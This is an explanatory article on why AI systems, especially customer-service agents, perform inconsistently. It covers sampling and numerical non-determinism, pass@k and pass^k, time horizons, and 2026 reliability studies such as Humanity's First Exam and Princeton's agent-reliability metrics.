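# How unstable AI performance leads to errors and wrong decisions, and how robustness testing finds the weaknesses

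## What stable performance means and where instability comes from

An AI system performs stably when it does what its users require every time they use it. Developers usually report an average, the share of test cases the system got right in a single run. That share can be high even if the system answers the same question differently at different times, or if a change of wording, a new group of customers or a software update makes its answers worse.

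An airline might hand its refund requests to an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it look up bookings and pay out money. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents of this kind in a simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer. The testers mark each conversation mainly by comparing the final booking database with the one correct end state, so the agent can word its replies as it likes as long as the right entries change.

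Two AI agents can each handle 90% of requests correctly but differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose Agent A fails on every ticket paid for partly with a voucher, which is a tenth of all tickets, and handles the rest correctly every time. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on any request. Once staff notice Agent A's weakness, they can send voucher tickets to a colleague, and all other customers get the right answer. Nobody can predict which requests Agent B will get wrong, and a customer it wrongly refuses may well get the money by asking again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. They point out that the airline then risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation because it has treated customers in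 the same position differently.

### The basic terms

A *performance requirement* is a level of performance that a system must reach under stated conditions, such as making the right decision on 99 of every 100 refund requests. *Operating conditions* are the range of inputs, users, tools and surroundings the system has to work with. For an airline's refund system, these might be customers writing in English about tickets the airline sold itself, and a booking database that sometimes times out. A requirement without conditions means little, because almost any system can reach 99% on requests that are easy enough. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is a loose legal example. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently on both throughout their lifecycle. The instructions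 for use must declare the accuracy level, but the article doesn't set a number.

*Accuracy* is the share of test cases the system gets right. *Consistency* means giving the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. An agent that wrongly refuses every bereavement refund is perfectly consistent but, on those cases, never accurate. Real agents can also be more accurate without being more consistent. On Princeton HAL's public leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency of outcome, while one with 80.8% accuracy scores 0.65.

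*Robustness* means maintaining performance when inputs or surroundings change in ways that should not matter, or when something goes wrong with them. A robust agent treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike, and it retries a database call that times out instead of telling the customer that no booking exists. *Reliability* is the likelihood that the system does what users require each time, and it depends on both consistency and robustness. If an agent answers the same message correctly a hundred times in a row but fails when the customer writes the date in another format, it is consistent but not reliable.

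Sources define reliability differently, which matters when comparing them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition from an international standard that also specifies a period of time: the item must "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Rabanser and colleagues also include in reliability whether a system's stated confidence tracks its success and how bad its failures are. They concede that the classical definition does not transfer directly to AI agents. It presupposes an agreed meaning of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions, and an agent working on the open web has none of these. A refund agent working from one written policy probably comes closer to meeting these requirements.

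### Sources of instability

The most familiar source is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws a token at random in those proportions. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token. If "approve" scores one point above "deny" and these are the only two options, the software draws "approve" 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and practically always as T nears zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how one different token in an agent can lead to a different tool call, whose result feeds into the next step, so that for the same message one run asks the customer a question and another passes the case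 to a human. They also note that a run repeats exactly if the engineer fixes the random-number generator, the model, its input, the method of drawing tokens and the machine's arithmetic.

That last condition is hard to meet even with the temperature at zero. The software then always takes the top-scoring token, which should remove all variation, yet some remains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this unintentional non-determinism (different outputs for identical inputs) from the intentional kind that sampling produces. The unintentional kind starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds,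 so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. The researchers sent one large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", which is harmless in itself, but the texts diverged from there. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. The deterministic software was slower, however. In a separate timing test, its best version took 42 seconds to do work that the ordinary software did in 26.

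In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how rounding differences affect test scores. They ran four small models with sampling off on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit reduced it to zero on the competition and nearly to zero on the larger set. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation, because the operations a model uses to produce text give bit-identical results when repeated on the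 same batch. Both agree that rounding is the underlying cause and that batch size affects the results.

Rounding changes an answer only where the choice was already close. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on the other. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern across several chips and models. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. A refund agent would probably be least consistent on requests at the edge of the policy, but this is an inference from tokens to decisions that none of these studies tested.

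Batching is not the only cause of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, so that no other traffic could interfere, and still found that answers diverged when the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the dependence on batching as still a problem for anyone who treats temperature zero as repeatable. Removing all the variation would still leave the errors, because a deterministic agent that wrongly refuses a customer will refuse the same customer again in the same words.

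Another kind of instability is sensitivity to wording and format, in which the answer changes because the input changed in a way that should not affect it. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems multiple-choice questions about tissue slides, then reworded the questions and asked them again. Accuracy did not measurably change for any of the systems, but between 8% and 23% of the individual answers did, so about as many right answers must have turned wrong as wrong ones turned right. Accuracy scores on a leaderboard do not show these changes, which matter to a patient whose diagnosis depends on how the question is phrased.

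Rewording a prompt does not always have an effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a study of which of two things models put first when, for example, rain falls on both a watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. But the study measured overall rates, which can hold steady while many individual answers change. Overall accuracy also held steady for Zhang and colleagues.

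*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. An agent that passed its tests on flights between 20 American cities may do worse on international tickets. Shift does the most damage when the system has learned a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that SlideChat, a pathology assistant, answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. Roughly 31 points of its score came from regularities in its training material, which the questions at another hospital may not share. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

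*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the system's behaviour or the relationship between inputs and correct answers. For example, a storm can fill the queue with a type of cancellation that used to be rare. Or the airline may extend its refund deadline from 24 hours to 48, so that an agent still applying the old rule makes mistakes on requests it used to get right. The agent has not changed in either case, so detecting drift requires continued checking after release.

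Finally, people change the model or the software around it. A supplier replaces the model with a new version, or an engineer edits the rules that turn the model's text into a database command. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a flight database that returns a date as "2025-01-15" on Monday and, after an update, as "Jan 15, 2025" on Tuesday. An agent that relied on the old format may fail without warning. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the program that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

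### Why aviation and nuclear engineering treat variation as a fault

Rabanser and colleagues compared safety-critical industries and found that consistency was a basic requirement in every industry they examined. US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors. Rail signalling standards require predictable interlocking, the mechanism that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Rabanser and colleagues grant that variety is useful in a brainstorming tool, but write that in these fields "variance is a liability", even where average performance is acceptable.

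Suppose a protection system must shut a reactor down within two seconds. A system that averages one second but occasionally takes five fails this requirement, because the requirement applies to each emergency separately. Variation also makes a test result less informative. When a deterministic program passes a test, the engineer knows it will handle that input the same way every time, provided that nothing around it changes. If the system's behaviour varies, a pass shows only one of its possible behaviours, and the engineer has to repeat the test many times to learn the range.

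The comparison is based on standards, so it is good evidence of what regulators demand, but it doesn't show how much each demand improves safety. Software can also give repeatable results and still be incorrect. Even so, judging variation separately from the average seems worth adopting for AI, especially because the Princeton group found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability in its own experiments on 15 models released over 24 months.

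### Error, wrong decision and harm

An *error* is a wrong output. A *wrong decision* follows when a person or another piece of software acts on it, and *harm* is the loss or injury that results. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which all three occurred. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was an error, because the airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel. Relying on the advice, the customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and he lost money when the airline turned down his claim. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay him damages. One conversation is not enough to tell whether the chatbot was unstable, because it may have given every customer the same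 wrong answer.

An error does not always lead to a wrong decision or to harm. A clerk who checks the agent's draft may catch the error before anyone acts on it. An agent that skips an identity check has broken a rule, but no harm follows that time if the caller is the account holder. When the agent pays out refunds itself, however, an error is immediately a wrong decision. How much instability an airline can tolerate therefore depends on what checks are made before the agent's output is acted on. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

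### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers every step from a rounding difference to a customer's loss, so researchers and investigators use different methods for different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Probability theory | How often will a system fail, given its accuracy and consistency and some assumptions about how failures cluster? |
| Repeated runs | Does the same task get the same result each time? |
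| Altered inputs | Does the result change when the wording, format or surroundings change and the right answer does not? |
| Worst-case search and proof | Does any input within a stated range make the system fail? |
| Experiments on people | When the output is wrong, do people notice, or do they act on it? |
| Field studies | Does performance hold up at a new site, with its own users and data? |
| Failure investigations | What sequence of events led to a particular harm? |
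| Long-term monitoring | Does the system still meet its requirement months or years later? |

An airline deciding whether to let its AI agent pay refunds unsupervised would need to answer most of these questions and weigh the answers together. Engineers call the result a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

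## What probability theory says about instability and error

Two systems with the same average accuracy make the same expected number of errors, even if one is steady and the other erratic. At 90% accuracy, an airline that handles a million refund requests should expect 100,000 wrong answers from either system. A buyer needs to know more than the accuracy, though, because this count treats every error as separate and equally serious. In practice, the same task comes up again, one failure can ruin a longer job, some errors do more harm than others, and staff can prepare only for the errors they expect.

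We can measure the difference by defining the two airline agents from the previous section exactly. System A always solves 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten. System B solves each task with probability 0.9 on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. On one pass through the tasks, A makes exactly ten errors. B makes ten on average with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so it usually makes between four and sixteen. If B happens to make ten, both systems score 90%. On a second pass, A fails the same ten tasks again, whereas B fails on average only one of the ten it failed the first time.

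### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a system solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. For System A, p is 1 on 90 tasks and 0 on ten, so neither measure changes with k.

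| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of eight attempts (pass@8) | 90% | 99.999999% |
| All eight attempts (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 90% | 97.2% |

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can run each attempt against automatic checks and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service. An airline can't let an agent answer eight times and keep the right reply, because it doesn't yet know which one is right. If eight customers send System B the same request, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

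Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent solves a task on six of eight runs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. In general, with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Squaring the 75% success rate gives 56%, which is slightly too high because it also pairs each run with itself. The estimate holds only if earlier attempts don't change the environment for later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Anyone testing a refund agent has to restore the booking database between runs, or the ticket will already be refunded when the second attempt starts.

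Most real systems lie between A and B. For two attempts, pass^2 equals the square of the average accuracy plus the variance of p across tasks. B has no such variance, so its pass^2 is 0.81. A has a variance of 0.09, so its pass^2 is 0.90. Similarly, raising a published accuracy to the eighth power gives the lowest pass^8 the system could have, and the true figure is higher if some tasks are harder than others.

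The research organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports a mixture of the two patterns. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would be expected to do so if runs of the same task matched only by chance. The agents' failures were therefore a good deal more like A's than average accuracy alone would suggest.

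### Voting and fencing

An engineer can remove most of B's errors by running it three times and taking the majority answer. The vote is right if all three runs are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Five runs would raise this to 99.1%. Voting does nothing for A, since three copies of the same wrong answer win the vote.

Voting helps only if three conditions are met. First, the system must solve the task more often than not. If p is 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Second, the answers must be comparable, which is easy for "approve" and "deny" but hard for three different letters to a customer. Third, the vote must come before the action, because an agent that carries out the refund on every run pays the customer three times. On the GPT-5 pattern, voting could help only within the third of tasks where results varied,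 and only on those the agent usually got right.

The way to handle A's failures is a rule that excludes the tasks it fails, like the rule that sends voucher tickets to a colleague. Excluding those ten tasks leaves A with no errors on the remaining 90, whereas excluding any ten of B's tasks removes one expected error and leaves nine. But the rule must rely on a feature that staff can recognise in advance. If the ten tasks share no such feature, staff can block those ten and still not know which of next week's requests will fail.

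### Jobs in which every step must succeed

A's advantage disappears when a job consists of different tasks instead of the same one repeated, because the success rate per task then matters more than consistency. If a job needs eight tasks drawn at random from the 100, and all must succeed, A completes it about 42% of the time and B 43%.

If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A twenty-step job succeeds about 82% of the time when each step has a 99% chance of success, and about 98% of the time when each has a 99.9% chance. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.95% of the time. An error rate that looks negligible in a test of single steps can therefore be far too high for an agent that has to look up a booking, check the fare rules, calculate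 a sum and pay it.

The formula assumes that any failed step ruins the job, but agents can sometimes recover, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a database lookup works 95% of the time, times out 4% of the time and returns the wrong booking 1% of the time. An agent that gives up after a timeout gets 20 lookups in a row right only 36% of the time. One that keeps retrying after timeouts gets each lookup right with probability 0.95/0.96, or about 99%, and all 20 right about 81% of the time.

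*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) generalises this calculation with a Markov chain, a model in which the agent moves between states such as planning and calling a tool until it ends in success or failure. The probability of each move depends only on the current state, and the method checks whether an agent's logs fit that assumption. On seven controlled test systems, the predicted success curves came within 5.3 percentage points of results not used to fit the model. The method has not yet been tried on raw τ-bench conversations.

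### Time horizons at 50% and at higher success rates

METR summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which it predicts the agent will succeed with a stated probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on METR's new, harder tasks.

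METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the four-to-six-times difference also applied to a 27-hour horizon at 50%, the 80% horizon would be roughly five to seven hours, though this is an extrapolation.

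Compounding offers an explanation for the gap. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then halves with every additional stretch of the same length, as with radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, which gives these figures for a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

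| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.014 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2 minutes |

The lower rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The constant rate also looks doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. At 80%, where there are measurements, the formula somewhat overestimates the horizon, predicting 44 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 25.

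Even the measured horizons are uncertain in absolute terms. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes how METR times its human experts and finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks may matter more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data on real internal work with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, which converts a general index of benchmark scores into METR's units. Still, a horizon from tidy, automatically scored tasks is weak evidence that an agent meets a requirement on a company's own messier work.

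A single horizon also doesn't show the difference between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that a 50% figure can't distinguish an agent with a consistent strategy from one that succeeds completely on some runs and fails badly on others.

### Testing the independence assumption

According to Zhao, Ord has since dropped the constant failure rate, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao argues that horizon curves can't establish this either, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%, and that neither rate ever changes. Among short tasks, the average rate is 5.5% per minute. Among hour-long tasks, the agent solves practically none of the hard ones, so making the tasks a minute longer reduces its successes by only about 1%. The combined curve therefore looks like a falling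 failure rate, although the rate is constant within each task.

Repeated runs help to distinguish these explanations. If the failure rate were constant within every task, four attempts at a one-hour task would carry the same risk of failure as one attempt at a four-hour task. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it was only about 2.3 times shorter, so making a task longer reduced success more than repeating it did. Either the risk rises as an agent works through a task, or longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao shows that results recorded only at the end of each run are usually not enough to determine which.

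In one experiment, Zhao recorded every step as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of arithmetic. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at a length of 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued. In three further experiments, one of them on a different model, the steps shared by the shorter and longer tasks also went wrong more often in the longer ones.

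On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct starting value, failure rates returned to about the level of a short task. Splitting a long job may therefore help if someone or something can verify the intermediate result. For the two open models tested, measuring one step on its own and raising its success rate to the nth power would have overestimated success over n steps. The tasks were artificial sums, and agents with tools may behave differently.

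### Errors with unequal costs

Systems that make the same number of errors can cause different losses. Suppose 90 of the 100 tasks are refunds of $50 and ten are refunds of $5,000, and each error costs the airline the value of the refund. B's expected loss is a tenth of the total, or $5,450. A loses $500 if its ten fixed failures are all small refunds and $50,000 if they are the ten large ones. A's consistent errors can therefore cost much less or much more than B's random ones, depending on which tasks A fails, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which tasks those are.

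Losses can also grow faster than the number of errors. An airline's complaints desk might be able to correct 12 errors in every batch of 100 requests before customers miss their flights. System A always makes ten errors, so the desk can correct them all. System B also averages ten but makes 13 or more in about a fifth of batches. With B, the airline has to pay for spare staff or accept that some customers will miss their flights.

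### Decisions at a threshold

Many systems act when a score passes a threshold, so a small change in the score can reverse the decision. Suppose the airline's agent approves a refund when its score is at least 0.50. A certain request would score 0.48 without noise, but the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent approves the request if noise adds at least 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, which happens about 34% of the time if the noise is normally distributed. Two runs on the same request would produce different decisions about 45% of the time, although their scores would typically differ by only a few hundredths.

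Noise mainly reverses decisions on requests that score near the threshold. A request that would score 0.40 without noise crosses it only 2.3% of the time. If the noise-free scores of all requests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise would reverse about 4% of decisions. A bank or hospital whose cases cluster around its threshold would see many more reversals from the same noise.

Averaging several runs makes a reversal less likely because the standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. At a score of 0.48, the chance of a reversal falls from 34% with one run to 21% with four and about 5% with 16. Settling close cases this way takes many runs, so it may be cheaper to have a person review every case that scores between 0.40 and 0.60. Neither remedy shows that the threshold or the underlying score is right. If the customer at 0.48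 is entitled to the refund, noise produces the correct decision about a third of the time, and averaging makes the wrong decision more likely.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting the average squared error into two parts. Let y be the right answer and ŷ the system's output, which varies from run to run around its average E[ŷ]. Then

E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ] − y)² + Var(ŷ)

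The first part is the squared *bias*, where the bias is the distance between the system's average output and the right answer. The second is the *variance*, the spread of the outputs around their average. The formula comes from writing ŷ − y as (ŷ − E[ŷ]) + (E[ŷ] − y) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from an average cancel out.

Systems A and B have the same total squared error but divide it differently between bias and variance. If a correct result counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the right answer is always 1. A always outputs 0 on its ten failing tasks, so its squared bias is 1 on a tenth of the tasks, or 0.10 overall, and its variance is 0. B's average output is 0.9 on every task, so its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, also totaling 0.10. Averaging many runs of B removes the variance. A majority vote can also remove the squared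 bias, because 0.9 is closer to 1 than to 0.

A system can be consistent and still wrong, because low variance does not limit bias. An agent that pays $180 on every $200 refund has zero variance and a mean squared error of 400. An agent that pays $200 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, has no bias and the same mean squared error. Averaging four independent calculations before paying would cut the second agent's mean squared error to 100 but leave the first agent's at 400. Correcting the first agent's formula would remove its error entirely.

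Making a system repeatable can remove a way to correct its errors. If an engineer fixes B's random-number generator so that each task always gets the same draw, B will still fail about ten tasks in 100, but it will fail the same ones every time, so a vote over repeated runs will no longer help. Setting the temperature to zero can do better when the answer is a single token, because B's most likely token is the right one. In a longer answer, choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the decision that the system would reach most often.

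## Experiments that repeat the same task many times

Systems A and B are invented examples. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Princeton gave real AI systems the same tasks several times to see how consistently they performed. DeepMind used questions that most people find easy, and the Princeton group used tasks that take an agent many steps.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released its test on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can solve, which hides how often it fails at simple ones. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

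Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question, called the seed, and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. DeepMind gave each model every prompt six times, without web search or code. The main score extends pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, to whole families. It requires a model to answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in all. Kelly and colleagues compare this score with the share of families that the model solves at least once.

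The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and solved every family at least once. They got all 16 answers right in 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and solving 92.4% of families every time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7% of families every time, and the weakest model solved 18.6%. For every model, the share of families solved every time was lower than the share solved at least once, by between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points.

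Some of that gap is expected, because a model must get all 16 answers right to complete a family. But if Astra's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would complete only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually completes 92.4%, so its errors cluster in certain families. Its 97.8% accuracy and 92.4% completion rate would fit a model that made no errors in about 92% of families and got more than a quarter of its answers wrong in the rest. Astra therefore resembles System A, the imaginary system with fixed failures, in having a limited set of weak spots, but it sometimes answers correctly in those spots, while System A never does.

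DeepMind chose seeds that had already caused errors, so Astra should fail less often on ordinary easy questions than these scores suggest. The researchers tried each candidate four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts was wrong. A question that each model answers correctly 99% of the time has an 18% chance of producing an error in 20 attempts, while one that each model answers correctly 80% of the time has a 99% chance. Reviewers also required the failure to look absurd for such a capable model. This selection probably lowers scores most for models similar to the five tested, since those five models' mistakes determined which questions were kept.

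Calling the questions "easy" also needs qualification. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. That figure doesn't measure how many people would get all 16 answers in a family right. The exam supports the claim that models are less dependable on these questions than their single-attempt scores suggest, but not that they do worse than people.

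Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all errors to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so prompts with an image produced on average at least about twice as many errors as those without. When Kelly and colleagues gave models more time to reason before answering, it helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because further reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread.

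The scores are given to one decimal place, but the ranking is less exact than that. Rojas notes that DeepMind calculated its margins of error by resampling whole families, which is sensible because a model that fails one variant is likely to fail the others. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of up to about 4.5 points either way. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between the first and last of the top five, but it could easily change the order of models with similar scores. DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

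### The Princeton study of agents

The exam leaves out tools and long conversations so that its results reflect the model alone. Rabanser and colleagues instead tested complete agents, built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second consisted of 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

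Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model supported it. The researchers then ran the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with changes to the format of the data and tools, and with simulated failures that affected each tool call with probability 0.2. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

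| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task |
| | Path (two metrics) | Similarity between runs in the types of action taken, and in their order |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, rewording (three metrics) | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
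| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident of the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

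The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Even their separate safety score, which multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, can hide them. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks or two of medium severity.

Outcome consistency comes from the variance of a result that counts as 1 or 0. That variance is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

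1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. System A therefore scores 1.00. System B, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, scores 0.8², or 0.64. These scores use the corrected metric from Rabanser and colleagues' conference paper. An earlier preprint stated the calculation wrongly, so consistency scores quoted from it need checking against the conference version.

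Measuring consistency over five runs makes an agent look somewhat steadier than it is. System B has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, which would give it a perfect score of 1. On average, its measured consistency would be 0.71 instead of the true value of 0.64. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of zero.

### What the Princeton group found

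Outcome consistency was low throughout, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both sets of tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in other runs. They tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues had expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, since an agent should nearly always solve the easy ones and nearly always fail the hard ones.

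Rewording the task made a larger difference than breakdowns. Most agents scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data changed format, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive because a timeout, unlike a paraphrase, is a real fault.

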